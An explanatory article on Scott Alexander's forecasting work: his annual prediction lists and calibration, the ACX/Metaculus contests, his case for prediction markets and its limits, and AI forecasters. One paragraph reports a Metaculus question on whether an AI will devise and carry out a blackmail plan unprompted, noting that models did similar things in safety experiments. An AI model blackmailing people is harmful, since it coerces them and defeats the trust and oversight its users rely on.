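# Scott Alexander on forecasting: his prediction contests, his case for prediction markets, and his AI forecasts

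## What prediction lists and contests has Scott Alexander run?

Scott Alexander is an American psychiatrist and essayist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, the successor to Slate Star Codex. Since 2014 he has published yearly lists of predictions with a probability attached to each. He began the lists to grade his own predictions, and they have since grown into an annual contest with about three thousand entrants. He later helped write *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of how AI might develop.

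### Terms and platforms

Forecasts such as "70% that the Tokyo Olympics happen on schedule" can be checked only in batches, because events given 70% should fail to happen three times in ten. A forecaster has good *calibration* if about 70% of the events given 70% come true, about 90% of those given 90%, and so on.

Good calibration is compatible with knowing very little. Someone who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning will be well calibrated, and no help in deciding whether to take an umbrella. The *Brier score* catches this. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

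- 80% on an event that happens: (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04
- 80% on an event that does not happen: (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64

Lower is better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25.

Four websites recur in this history. Metaculus asks people for probabilities instead of bets, scores their answers, and combines them into one forecast that gives more weight to people with better records. The other three are prediction markets, where people trade shares that pay out if a stated event happens, so the price can be read as a probability. Manifold uses play money that users cannot cash out, while Polymarket and Kalshi use real money. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that the real-money sites became a multi-billion dollar industry only in the past year or so. The early contests relied mostly on Manifold and Metaculus.

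### The annual lists

Each recent list had about a hundred short statements. *Grading My 2021 Predictions*, on Astral Codex Ten, reprints Alexander's list for 2021, which has 108. Some are about public events ("Yang is New York mayor", 80%). Many others are about his own life, including whether he would be engaged by the end of the year (60%) and how many patients his practice would have. He redacted the personal ones that touched on other people's privacy. He grouped the statements by topic and gave nearly all of them probabilities in multiples of 10%, with a few at 1%, 5% or 95%.

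After the year ended he marked each statement as true or false as of 31 December. He threw out items that were too ambiguous to call, or that depended on something which never happened. Then he turned the low probabilities around, so that "Newsom recalled as CA governor: 5%" became a 95% forecast that Newsom would stay. With everything at 50% or above, he could count the share he got right in each band. These are the counts for 2021 and for the year before, which he graded in Astral Codex Ten's *2020 Predictions*:

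| Stated probability | Right in 2020 | Right in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 of 9 (22%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| 60% | 8 of 16 (50%) | 11 of 22 (50%) |
| 70% | 15 of 21 (71%) | 20 of 26 (77%) |
| 80% | 14 of 22 (64%) | 20 of 23 (87%) |
| 90% | 16 of 19 (84%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |

In 2021 he also got all eight of his 95% and 99% predictions right. His most overconfident year was 2020. He traced most of the misses to expecting COVID lockdowns to end much sooner than they did and failing to foresee a dispute with the *New York Times* that led him to take Slate Star Codex offline. In partial defence, he argued that a forecaster who allows for rare strange years, without knowing which years those will be, should look slightly underconfident in ordinary years and badly overconfident in strange ones. He estimated that he was 4% underconfident in 2019 and about 10% overconfident in 2020. The argument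 is reasonable, but two years are too few to test it, and he postponed the check across all years that might be enough.

Each band also contains few predictions. If 22 independent events each have an 80% chance, the share that comes true will typically differ from 80% by eight or nine percentage points by chance, and the 64% in 2020 fell short by about twice that. The events were not independent, however, since one wrong guess about lockdowns made several predictions wrong at once. The 60% band came out at 50% in both years (19 right out of 38), which chance could easily produce. Alexander saw no consistent pattern in his errors, and the counts are consistent with that. Outsiders have mostly been impressed, and Cold Takes' *Track records for those who have made lots of predictions* names him among a handful of individuals with good records.

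The 50% band caused an argument every year. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten pointed out that a yes-or-no question has no natural direction. "There will be a Supreme Court appointment" and "there will be no Supreme Court appointment" are the same forecast if both get 50%. Alexander got 2 of his nine 50% items for 2020 right, but he would have got 7 right if he had worded them the other way round. So the band cannot show bad calibration unless the author follows a fixed wording rule, such as always stating the change rather than the status quo. Alexander conceded the point when he graded his 2019 list, in a post carried by the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2020), but kept the items because he was truly unsure about some things.

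The forum post *2020 predictions* argues for comparing forecasters, because a 50% forecast becomes meaningful once a second person answers the same question. If one person gives 50% and another gives 90%, the first scores 0.25 whatever happens, and the second scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't.

In February 2018, in a post carried by the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2018), Alexander wrote that his yearly lists were starting to reach the limit of their usefulness, because little changes from one year to the next and most of what does change is hard to turn into a statement that can be scored. So he wrote a list for the next five years, to be graded in February 2023. According to Bayesian Investor's *5 Year Predictions* (2023), he graded it and followed it with another for 2028. He also continued the yearly lists.

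The more damaging criticism came from Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger and former trader who used to add his own probabilities to Alexander's lists. He argued in *Evaluating 2021 ACX Predictions* that calibration is only a small part of predicting well, because people who write their own questions can choose easy ones. Fifty forecasts of 99% that the sun will rise would produce an excellent calibration graph. A LessWrong user, Simon M, compared the two men's 2021 probabilities with market prices and found that Mowshowitz beat Alexander and the markets beat both. The comparison with Alexander was not quite fair to him, because Mowshowitz had seen Alexander's probabilities before choosing his own.

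### From one man's list to a contest

For 2022, Sam Marks, a mathematics graduate student, proposed having many people answer the same list of questions without seeing each other's answers. He ran the contest with Eric Neyman, who was studying how to combine forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *Predictions For 2022* gave entrants the same rules Alexander had set for himself. They could not look at prediction markets, and they could spend at most five minutes researching each question. If they left a question blank, they took Alexander's number by default. The prize was a free subscription and "eternal glory".

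The 2022 contest had 508 entrants and 71 questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2022*. Marks and Neyman used a logarithmic score, which penalises a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. The penalty for saying 50% is 0.69 either way, while the penalty for saying 99% and being wrong is 4.6, so a few confident errors can ruin an entry's score. The resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether an event counts as having happened, also caused problems. Nancy Pelosi announced that she would step down as Democratic leader but stay in Congress, which didn't count as retiring under the question as written, although the pundit who had posed it scored it as a yes. Corrections of this kind changed the order of third to fifth place, and Alexander ended up giving prizes to seven people.

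For 2023 he made the contest official, with fifty questions. Metaculus' *Announcing the ACX 2023 Prediction Contest!* (2022) presented them as a common standard for comparing forecasters and forecasting sites. Astral Codex Ten's *2023 Prediction Contest* described two ways to enter. "Blind mode" kept the old limits and closed on 10 January. Alexander then published the anonymised blind answers, which numbered 3,295 according to Astral Codex Ten's *Stage 2 Of Prediction Contest*, and opened "full mode". Full-mode entrants had until 1 February and could use any source, including markets and everyone else's guesses. About 460 people entered this mode. Alexander offered prizes of $500, one of them for an entrant picked at random.

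The table shows where various forecasters would have placed among the entrants. The 2023 column comes from Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2023?*. A superforecaster is someone with a proven record of unusually accurate forecasts, and Samotsvety is a well-known forecasting team.

| Forecaster | Percentile, 2022 | Percentile, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander | 54th | 88th |
| Median superforecaster | 84th | 70th |
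| Average of all entrants' answers | 84th | 95th |
| Average of superforecasters' answers | 97th | between 95th and 98th |
| Prediction markets (Manifold only in 2023) | 99.5th | 89th |
| Samotsvety | – | 98th |
| Metaculus | – | 99.5th |

In both years, a simple average of the forecasts beat the great majority of individual forecasters, because their errors partly cancelled out. Averaging the forecasts of a few good forecasters did better still.

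The markets' results are harder to interpret. In 2022 traders had the advantage of unlimited research time, while contestants had five minutes, but most of the markets had fewer than ten traders each. In 2023 Manifold's markets averaged around 150 participants and still did worse than the median answer of 150 randomly chosen entrants, which seems to count against the theory that betting improves a crowd's judgment. Alexander was surprised enough to ask someone to double-check the result.

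Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, did best of the well-known entrants in 2023, outscoring all but four people. He started with Manifold's prices and compared them with the blind answers of superforecasters, counting only those who had put the chances of the S&P 500 and Bitcoin rising between 30% and 80%. He reasoned that someone who claims to know where the stock market is going is probably overconfident elsewhere too. He then adjusted the forecasts by hand where he strongly disagreed.

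An entrant who answered 50% on every question would have slightly beaten one who earned the mean score on each. Readers on Astral Codex Ten suggested that this was because the scoring rule heavily penalizes extreme errors and some entrants had answered 1% and 99% as a gamble on first place.

### Metaculus takes over

Alexander handed the contest to Metaculus for 2024. Metaculus' *ACX 2024 Prediction Contest* (2024) let entrants revise their answers until 21 January, when the site recorded every standing forecast. Metaculus hid the combined community forecast until February so that nobody could copy it, and ranked people by how much better they did than the other entrants on the same questions. The top five shared $2,500. Metaculus' *ACX 2025 Prediction Contest* (2025) had 36 questions and a $10,000 prize pool.

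The 2026 contest again offered $10,000 in prizes. This time readers suggested all the questions, and the ten best contributors won between $150 and $700 each. Forecasts were due by 17 January. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* invited people to enter a bot as well as their own forecasts. In his call for questions on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast, Alexander promised separate prizes for bots, which would compete against humans and one another.

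Bots had already done well. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 419* congratulates the winners of "last year's" contest. This must be the 2025 contest, because the post comes just before the February 2026 links in Astral Codex Ten's *Sitemap* (2026) and describes the 2026 contest as closed to new entries. Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy and has long been a top forecaster on Metaculus, came first of 2,975. Two bots, GreeneiBot2 and metac-o1+asknews, came 9th and 11th. GreeneiBot2 had earlier taken third prize in a bots-only tournament, according to Metaculus' *Announcing the Winners of the Q1 2025 AI Forecasting Benchmark Tournament*. Metac-o1+asknews is a template that Metaculus built from OpenAI's o1 model and a news-search tool. Bots have improved since then. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts them level with or ahead of the best humans, while Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval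 Summer 2026 Results*, finds professionals ahead by a statistically insignificant margin.

### Base rates and luck

In Entropic Thoughts' *ACX 2025 Prediction Contest Retrospective*, one entrant reviewed the 2025 questions, and the best answers there came from asking how often that kind of event happens. One question was whether Google, Meta, Amazon, Tesla or X would accept cryptocurrency as payment by the end of the year. If 5% of large technology companies started doing so, which would already be a lot, the chance that at least one of the five would be among them is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. The crowd's much higher figure made sense only if nearly one company in five was about to switch. Another question was whether US deportations would double within a fiscal year. Bureaucracies rarely double their output that fast, perhaps one time in thirteen by the entrant's estimate, so a low probability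 was right.

The same method also produced some of the worst answers. Asked whether Argentina's measured poverty rate would fall, the entrant reasoned that living standards seldom change much in a year. That is true, but the question was about an index, which can jump. Most of the difficulty lies in choosing the right comparison class. Over 32 questions, the entrant's Brier score was 0.21, against 0.17 for the community forecast. In an easier contest run by Vox the same year, the entrant scored 0.12 and the community about 0.07, so Brier scores from different sets of questions are not directly comparable.

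Elsewhere, that entrant placed 2nd of 838 in the last quarter of 2023 and 552nd of 709 in the next, which illustrates how much luck affects a single tournament. If two forecasters answer 32 independent questions, each with a true chance of 70%, and one correctly says 70% every time while the other says 60%, the worse forecaster still gets the better Brier score almost one time in four. The outcomes of real questions are correlated, which makes scores vary more, and among thousands of entrants someone will always have a very good year by chance.

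Some contest winners take extra risks to finish first. Ryan Kupyn, who won in 2022, thought that people were underrating the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine. He made his answers on inflation and asset prices more extreme than he would have if he had been answering each question on its own, because finishing last was no worse than finishing second. He estimated that he would have finished well below average without an invasion. Five of the fifteen top scorers in 2022 entered again in 2023, and they averaged the 88th percentile. Alexander concluded that most winners have roughly 90th-percentile skill and that luck accounts for the rest of their success.

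The forecasters to take seriously are those who repeatedly finish near the top. Wildeford placed 20th in 2022 and 12th in full mode in 2023 before winning the 2025 contest, and Karger nearly won in 2023 after an earlier 7th-place finish. The 2023 blind-mode winner gave only the pseudonym Small Singapore and did not answer Alexander's emails about the prize money. Nobody can tell from one contest whether that win was due to skill.

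## Why does Alexander favour prediction markets, and have they done what he hoped?

Alexander began a regular column on forecasting in February 2021. In the first one, *Metaculus Monday* (2021), he declared that prediction markets are the future but complained that he knew of only three and that none lived up to its potential. He blamed the US government, which treated betting on them as gambling. He soon renamed the column Mantic Monday. According to *Mantic Mondays*, an entry in an index to the blog, he first meant it as a roundup of news from the markets. In July 2021, in a post carried by the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2021), he wrote that he learned more from a 22% chance of monkeypox spreading than from an article full of cautious statements from health officials. He would count it "a minor victory" if news reports routinely quoted such odds.

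Alexander made his full case for prediction markets in December 2022, in the *Prediction Market FAQ* on Astral Codex Ten. He argues that in ideal conditions markets are both accurate and canonical, meaning that they give a single public estimate that people with different loyalties can all accept.

### The argument

Suppose a share that pays $1 if the Democrats win an election costs 30 cents. Nate Silver, an election forecaster with a good public record, puts their chance at 90%. If Silver is right, each share is worth 90 cents on average, three times its price. Buying shares pushes the price up, and it remains profitable on average until the price reaches 90 cents, which matches Silver's forecast.

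Alexander's argument for accuracy generalises from this example:

1. If a market did consistently worse than some known expert, anyone could profit on average by betting on the expert's opinion.
2. Somebody will notice, because noticing pays.
3. That person's bets will move the price to the expert's number.
4. So in the long run the market will be at least as accurate as any expert whose forecasts are public.

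The second step is the weak one, because an edge of a few percentage points takes hundreds of bets to tell apart from luck. The argument therefore rules out large errors much more securely than small ones. The evidence Alexander cites also supports a weaker conclusion. He finds that markets do about as well as Silver, usually beat polls and individual experts, and match or do slightly worse than the best algorithms for combining forecasts. In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), he discussed a paper in which markets on film takings improved on a simple model by only 6%. He replied that the model already used the number of screens showing each film and how often people searched for it, so there was little left to add.

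Alexander argues that prediction markets are useful even if they are no more accurate than Silver, because people disagree about whom to trust. He imagines a new virus that a Harvard epidemiologist gives a 70% chance of spreading to the US, a Yale epidemiologist 90%, and a man in a tinfoil hat 0%. Anyone who can weigh these forecasts better than the market does can make money by trading, so the price should reflect the best weighing available.

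Prices on different sites should also agree. If a Republican-run market gave the Democrats 10% and a Democrat-run market gave the Republicans 10%, a trader could buy one share of each for 20 cents total and collect $1 whichever party won. Such trades, called arbitrage, bring prices closer together. In 2022 Alexander found the big markets usually within 10% of each other, though not always within 1%.

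Alexander hoped that a single market price would offer a way out of the "crisis of trust" in experts and the media, because people who rejected the price would lose money until they changed their minds. But people who distrust a market can avoid this by not betting. Alexander expects some to do so, and says their refusal would at least show who is arguing in good faith.

### When correcting a price doesn't pay

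Alexander concedes that the argument fails when traders can make too little money. Prices on PredictIt, a US site, slightly favoured Republicans for years, and he made a few hundred dollars from this bias every election. He estimated that correcting it would take about $85,000, but the site's deal with regulators capped each bet at $850, and apparently too few other people bothered. On a smaller site, Futuur, traders gave a 25% chance that humans would reach Mars by 2024. The market held about $100, so correcting this absurd estimate would have earned him $33 after a year.

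Long waits for a payout cause a similar problem. If stocks return 5% a year, nobody should tie up money for a year to correct a 4% error. Alexander calculates that money invested at 4% a year would grow about twentyfold by 2100, so a bet on the 2100 election that only doubles the stake is a bad investment. A site could hold the stakes in index funds, but he doubts this would work in practice and prefers forecasting tournaments for long-range questions.

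The 2026 post *Prediction Markets Are Structurally Inaccurate When Forecasting Democratic Decline* makes the same complaint about markets on American democracy, noting that a savings account pays better than a bet that takes years to resolve. But some of its examples come from Manifold, which uses play money that can't be put in a savings account, so people must have other reasons too for showing little interest in distant questions.

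### Manipulation and rich traders

To show that manipulation fails, Alexander tried to manipulate a Manifold market on whether Austin Chen, one of the site's founders, would be charged with a felony. He spent $200 of the site's play money and pushed the price from 5% to 95%, but other traders brought it back to 5% within an hour.

In a much larger experiment, by contrast, manipulated prices had only partly recovered after sixty days. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, randomly assigned 817 Manifold markets to have their price raised by five percentage points, lowered by five, or left alone. The gap between the raised and lowered markets fell from 10 points to about 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after thirty days and 5.6 after sixty. Prices recovered more in markets with more traders, and where Metaculus had a forecast on the same question. A follow-up on markets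 whose currency could be exchanged for dollars gave broadly similar results.

The two findings are compatible. A 95% chance that Chen would face a felony charge looked ridiculous, while a move from 40% to 45% could easily reflect another trader's knowledge. The experiment also used small markets, with 27 traders on average, and excluded any where a five-point move would have cost more than about two dollars' worth of play money. So small distortions can last in small markets, but the experiment is far from showing that anyone can fool a big one.

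Alexander replied that anyone manipulating a big market would be giving money away. If a rich person spent $100 million pushing a market's estimate of the chance of global warming down to 1%, he wrote, the news would reach the front page of Reddit, and Goldman Sachs would correct the price if ordinary traders couldn't.

The 2024 US election came close to testing whether other traders can outweigh one rich person who tries to mislead a market. A French banker known as Theo bet between $30 million and $75 million on Donald Trump at Polymarket, though he was trying to make money rather than mislead anyone. Polymarket had been about four points more favourable to Trump than Metaculus, and the gap reached thirteen at the height of Theo's buying. In Astral Codex Ten's *Congrats To Polymarket, But I Still Think They Were Mispriced*, Alexander concluded that the market never corrected for the bet.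 To trade there, Americans needed cryptocurrency and a way round the site's ban on US users, and few would risk more than about $2,000 on one event. At that rate, it would have taken 15,000 to 35,000 people to match Theo.

Trump's victory does little to settle who was right. Polymarket gave Trump a 60% chance and Metaculus gave him 50%, so someone who was 90% sure that Metaculus was more accurate should now be 88% sure. Alexander argues that the 60% price was wrong because forecasting sites that don't use real money have a better record, and because the gap between them and Polymarket opened suddenly. But the gap would have looked the same if Theo had known something other bettors didn't. And if Alexander is right about the price, his earlier reply failed against a bet of roughly the size he had imagined.

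Arbitrage didn't produce a single canonical number for the election either. Traders seem to have moved prices on the other real-money sites to match Polymarket's, but Metaculus, Manifold and Silver stayed at about 50%.

### Insider trading

In his FAQ, Alexander argues that insider trading is bad for other traders but mostly good for everyone else, because it moves what insiders know into the price. He concedes that fear of insiders might drive other traders away and let small errors persist, and notes that economists disagree about the net effect. He responds to the worry that someone could cause an event to win a bet on it by saying that nobody poisons Elon Musk to profit from a fall in Tesla shares, and that prediction markets hold far less money than stock markets. His example is a PredictIt market on the presidency with a volume of about $600,000.

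Individual bets can now win nearly that much. Someone bet $32,000 on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, just before US forces seized him in January 2026. According to a reader on Astral Codex Ten, the bet won more than $400,000. *We Shouldn’t Want a World Run by Prediction Markets* (Wallace-Wells, 2026) describes a Polymarket user who made $553,000 on bets placed right before US and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Nobody has shown that either trader was an insider.

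Alexander discussed stories like these "under protest" in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* for January 2026, subtitled "The Monkey's Paw Curls". Polymarket settles about a thousand markets a month and Kalshi nearly five thousand, so a few scandals are weak evidence about the rest. He still held that insider trading should only make prices more accurate.

One of his own examples counts against that. Polymarket had agreed to use maps by the Institute for the Study of War, a research group, to decide whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad. A few hours before the deadline, the institute's map showed a Russian advance that had not happened. Polymarket paid out on "yes", the advance disappeared from the map, and the institute called the change unapproved and dismissed a staff member. If someone edited the map to win a bet, as Alexander assumes, the market made a public source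 of information less accurate.

Readers raised a broader worry about officials who can bet on their own decisions. Bets on surprising decisions pay the most, so these officials have a reason to make such decisions. Traders can adjust for this, but the price then partly reflects the chance that officials will act to win their bets, and officials still have some incentive to do so. So far, no government is known to have changed policy to win a bet.

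### Gambling and hedging

Alexander admitted in the FAQ that prediction markets are "sort of" gambling. He thought them less addictive and more useful than the sports betting and cryptocurrency already available, so legalising them would not make things much worse. In *Mantic Monday 5/13/24* (2024), he argued that gamblers dominated election betting because regulators kept everyone else out. If large bets were legal, he argued, defence contractors and fossil fuel companies would use them to insure against election results, and their money would outweigh the gamblers'.

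Trading volume grew, but the hoped-for change in who was betting did not follow. Shefrin's *Sports Betting and Prediction Markets Will Produce a Lot of Losers* cites $24.2 billion of trading on Polymarket and Kalshi in April 2026, up from $1.8 billion a year earlier. In January 2026 Alexander put sport at 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume and 37% of Polymarket's. Some of the other betting on Polymarket was no more worthwhile, including $686,000 on how often Elon Musk would tweet that week. Alexander accepted part of the blame: "Insofar as my advocacy helped make this possible, I am bad." But he said it had not seemed plausible in 2021 that a government would keep the usual limits on sports gambling and exempt prediction markets from them. The volume figures can't be used to separate new betting from betting that moved over from bookmakers, a distinction his original argument depended on.

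He still has hopes for hedging, which means reducing risk by betting on an outcome that would hurt you. Well-informed traders can only win money if someone else loses it, and hedgers willingly lose a little, as people do when they buy insurance. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* for March 2026 quotes an example from Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency Ethereum. A biotech share will be worth between $80 and $120 if one party wins an election and between $60 and $100 if the other does. If the share's owner bets $10 on the second party, they will have between $70 and $110 either way. Buterin calculates that this hedge is worth 58 cents to a typical risk-averse investor.

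Two of the people behind Manifold have started an exchange called MNX on this principle, beginning with contracts about AI. Alexander argues that hedgers don't distort prices, because other traders will bet against them whenever they push a price too far. That holds if the other traders don't mind the risk. If most businesses want insurance against the same disaster, whoever sells it will charge extra, and the price will overstate the disaster's probability.

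### "I don't feel revolutionized"

By January 2026 Alexander had the large, lightly regulated markets on world events that he had wanted in 2021 and had predicted would revolutionise society. "I don't feel revolutionized," he wrote. "Why not?" He didn't think the prices were the problem. Traders had bet $6 million on whether Khamenei would be out of power by the end of the month, and the 20% chance they gave it really helped him judge how serious the protests in Iran were.

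He offered several explanations. Perhaps people had not caught on, since articles about the protests never mentioned the odds. Perhaps few officials would act differently at 20% than at 40%. Very optimistically, public argument might already have become a bit more sensible without anyone noticing. Or the sites might be running markets on the wrong questions. He wanted answers to questions such as whether AI progress will lead all the way to AGI, whether building more housing lowers rents, and whether selling chips to China helps it win the AI race. Many of these are long-term, conditional or hard to settle, and he had named all three problems in the FAQ as weaknesses of markets.

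Alexander was relaxed about disputes over resolution criteria, and thought the sites had handled them about as well as possible. But he conceded one outright failure. When Polymarket's traders disagree about a result, owners of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote on it, and those who vote with the minority lose coins to the majority. Each voter therefore tries to vote as the others will, and the true answer is usually the obvious one to choose.

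In early 2025 the voters rejected a claim that Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the US. Traders who had bet on "yes" waited until Polymarket's staff were out of the office and made the same claim again. An employee recommended "no" with two minutes left, saw that it was too late to change the result, and switched to "yes", which won with 99%. In the FAQ, Alexander had expected specialised firms to settle such questions honestly to protect their reputations. Here, Polymarket's wish to look authoritative seems to have led its employee to back the wrong answer.

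An independent assessment by Dan Schwarz in Asterisk (2026) supports much of Alexander's disappointment. Schwarz built Google's current internal prediction market and now runs FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts and so competes with the markets. He started with about 194,000 Kalshi and Polymarket markets, mostly from January 2024 to March 2026. After removing sport, cryptocurrency, entertainment and similar topics, he was left with 6,797 that might be useful to someone.

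Trading in these useful markets peaked at $534 million a month around the 2024 election and has since fallen to about $466 million, even as the platforms grew rapidly. Trading in the median useful market fell from $81,000 to $42,000. Accuracy stopped improving in early 2025. Markets with more trading were more accurate, but only among those that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample.

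Schwarz found that prediction markets were most clearly useful for tracking known risks such as wars, where the press increasingly quotes the odds. That is the minor victory Alexander wished for in 2021, and it weakens the explanation that people have not caught on to the markets. Elsewhere there was little sign of demand. In 2021 Kalshi ran weekly markets on COVID cases and vaccinations, much as experts had recommended. They averaged $8,000 each, and no hospital or health agency seems to have used them. Metaculus has published well-calibrated forecasts for a decade, and they too have had little effect on institutions.

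In an interview with Collier in *Behind the scenes*, Schwarz said that writing better questions would be the easiest improvement. Alexander has long asked for something similar, a real-money site where users write and judge their own questions. Polymarket told him that it faced regulatory obstacles and feared badly written rules. Schwarz also doubted that the information now justifies the gambling and insider trading, since chatbots give good answers for less.

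Alexander has judged the markets more favourably in particular cases. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Polymarket's odds that the company would reach a $500 billion valuation that year fell from 90% to 76%, then recovered to 83%. Alexander had not considered that the order might do little harm, but he more or less came to believe it because of the prices. In July 2026 he argued that once AI forecasters are accurate enough for everyday questions, markets will matter mainly for canonicity, as a way to settle disagreements between different companies' AIs.

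### Conditional markets

Alexander calls conditional markets the strongest case for prediction markets being revolutionary. In the FAQ he imagines a government choosing between two vaccines. It opens one market on whether deaths will pass some threshold if it picks vaccine A, and another on the same question for vaccine B. It then chooses the vaccine whose market has the lower price and refunds everyone who bet in the other market. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed choosing government policies this way, a system called futarchy.

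Prices in conditional markets measure what tends to accompany a choice, which can differ from what the choice causes. Governments are more likely to order people to wear masks when an outbreak is bad, so prices could correctly imply more deaths with a mandate than without one even if masks save lives. Alexander found this objection, with the mask example, in a forecasting paper, and wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* in 2021 that he had somehow missed it before. The blogger Dynomight, in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, compares conditional markets to observational studies, which have the same weakness.

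In his January 2026 column, Alexander gives an example in which voters will choose a Democrat or a Republican, and the country may strike oil before the election. Striking oil would make the economy grow and make people more likely to vote Republican.

| | Chance | Growth under Democrat | Growth under Republican | Republican's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No oil | 75% | 5% | 2% | 50% |
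| Oil | 25% | 10% | 7% | 90% |

The Democrat adds three points of growth with or without oil. But the Republican wins in 60% of cases, and 37.5% of those have oil. The Democrat wins in the other 40%, and only 6.25% of those have oil. A market on growth if the Republican wins should settle at 0.375 × 7 + 0.625 × 2 = 3.875%, and a market on growth if the Democrat wins should settle at 0.0625 × 10 + 0.9375 × 5 = 5.3125%. The difference is 1.44 points, less than half the true effect. If oil added ten points of growth instead of five, the Republican's market would be slightly higher, and voters who followed the markets would pick the worse candidate.

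To fix this, Alexander proposes a second layer of markets, in which people bet today on what the first two prices will be on the day before the election. By then everyone will know whether there is oil. The Republican price will be 7% with oil and 2% without, and the Democratic price will be 10% with oil and 5% without. These second bets pay out no matter who wins the election, so both use the same 25% chance of oil. Today's prices in the second markets should be 0.25 × 7 + 0.75 × 2 = 3.25% for the Republican and 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 5 = 6.25% for the Democrat, which gives the correct difference of three points.

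Alexander wasn't sure whether the method still works if the parties' effects depend on the oil, though the AIs he asked said it does. They were right in the sense that it gives the average effect. If the Democrat's advantage were five points with oil and one point without, the second layer would show 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 1 = 2 points.

The method fails when voters respond to something that traders don't yet know. Suppose people in the oil region can tell that business is good and vote accordingly, but the news becomes public only after the election. Prices on the day before the election will then be the misleading 3.875% and 5.3125%, and the second layer will again give 1.44 instead of 3. Alexander recognises the problem but thinks his own version of it, in which voters notice a good economy before it shows up in the statistics, may be too far-fetched to matter. That seems optimistic, since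 official figures come out late and people know their own finances.

Traders in the Democratic market also have little reason to correct its price. With oil, the Democrat has a 10% chance of winning, so nine times in ten they just get their money back. Someone with a large bet in the second layer could therefore move the price cheaply.

Further problems arise when an organisation commits itself to follow the markets. According to *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026), Othman and Sandholm showed that in some designs a fully informed trader can profit by steering the decision to a worse option. One remedy, which *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) credits to Chen and colleagues, is to choose partly at random, giving the best-looking option a high probability and the others a small one. Traders then have a reason to price every option honestly. The randomness also breaks the link between the choice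 and hidden causes like the oil. But the organisation must sometimes choose an option it believes is wrong, which no country will accept when picking its president.

By July 2026 Alexander was writing that no resolution criteria can make a conditional market express the causal claim people usually want. He suggested asking an AI forecaster the causal question directly, even though nobody could grade its answer afterwards.

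## Which AI questions does he follow, and can AI now forecast as well as people?

Alexander's 2022 FAQ quotes a Metaculus question on when someone will announce the first general AI. To count, a single system has to do four things:

- pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges try hard to tell it apart from a human
- assemble a model car from written instructions, using robot hands
- score at least 75% in every subject of an academic test, and 90% on average
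- solve 90% of the interview-level problems in a programming benchmark at the first attempt

Each condition was a sensible stand-in for general ability when Metaculus chose it, but the conditions can stop matching what people care about. An AI that could do most office jobs would fail until it could also build the car. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) records that in November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem from 1859, found while working with the company's AI, Claude. A proof like that meets none of the four conditions. The forecast date therefore depends mostly on which condition takes longest to meet and on whether anyone runs the tests.

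Looser wording can make a question ambiguous. The 2026 contest asked whether an AI-made song would reach the top 20. One reader's estimate ranged from 5% to 80%, depending on whether a song counts if humans rewrote the words or used AI only for backing tracks.

A third approach is to ask about a number. The new exchange MNX has a contract on the highest score any AI will reach by the end of the year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The contract is easy to settle, but its result won't show whether the AI boom is a bubble or whether AI will be misaligned (pursue goals its makers didn't intend). Astral Codex Ten's January 2026 column lists both as important questions.

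### Four questions from 2026

After the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, Polymarket's odds that the company would reach a $500 billion valuation that year fell, then regained half of the loss. A contract tracking the company's expected value at its stock market debut fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion and returned to $550 billion within days, according to Astral Codex Ten. Traders gave the label only a 28% chance of lasting. A question in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) indicates that it was still in force on 1 May. Even so, Anthropic sold $93 billion of shares to the public in November, according to AI Forecast Ledger. Raising that much at a valuation below $500 billion would have meant selling more than 18% of the company, so its valuation very probably did reach $500 billion. In January, Polymarket's prices had implied that Anthropic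 would probably not go public in 2026.

Polymarket runs markets on which company will have the best AI on a given date. It usually settles them using LMArena, a leaderboard based on users' votes between pairs of answers. In January, traders gave Anthropic a 44% chance of still dominating coding in late March. Alexander finds longer-range markets more interesting, but none went past the middle of the year, and the June market did not list Google as an option.

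Metaculus has a question on whether an AI will devise and carry out a blackmail plan with no human prompting or support. In January, forecasters were confident that this would happen within about three years. Models had already done something similar, but only in carefully arranged safety experiments. Alexander wrote that he didn't understand the forecast and would check whether it changed after he drew attention to it.

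One question in the 2026 contest was whether the US would enact an AI safety statute or executive order by the end of the year. A statute that binds AI companies and an order that binds only federal agencies could both fit that wording, so a high probability would be little evidence of how strictly the government will regulate AI.

### How an AI forecaster works

In July 2026 Alexander announced that AI forecasters had arrived. An AI forecaster usually combines an ordinary model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, with a scaffold, a program that takes the model through a long research process. The scaffold supplies prompts and search tools, and controls when the model passes part of the work to other copies of itself.

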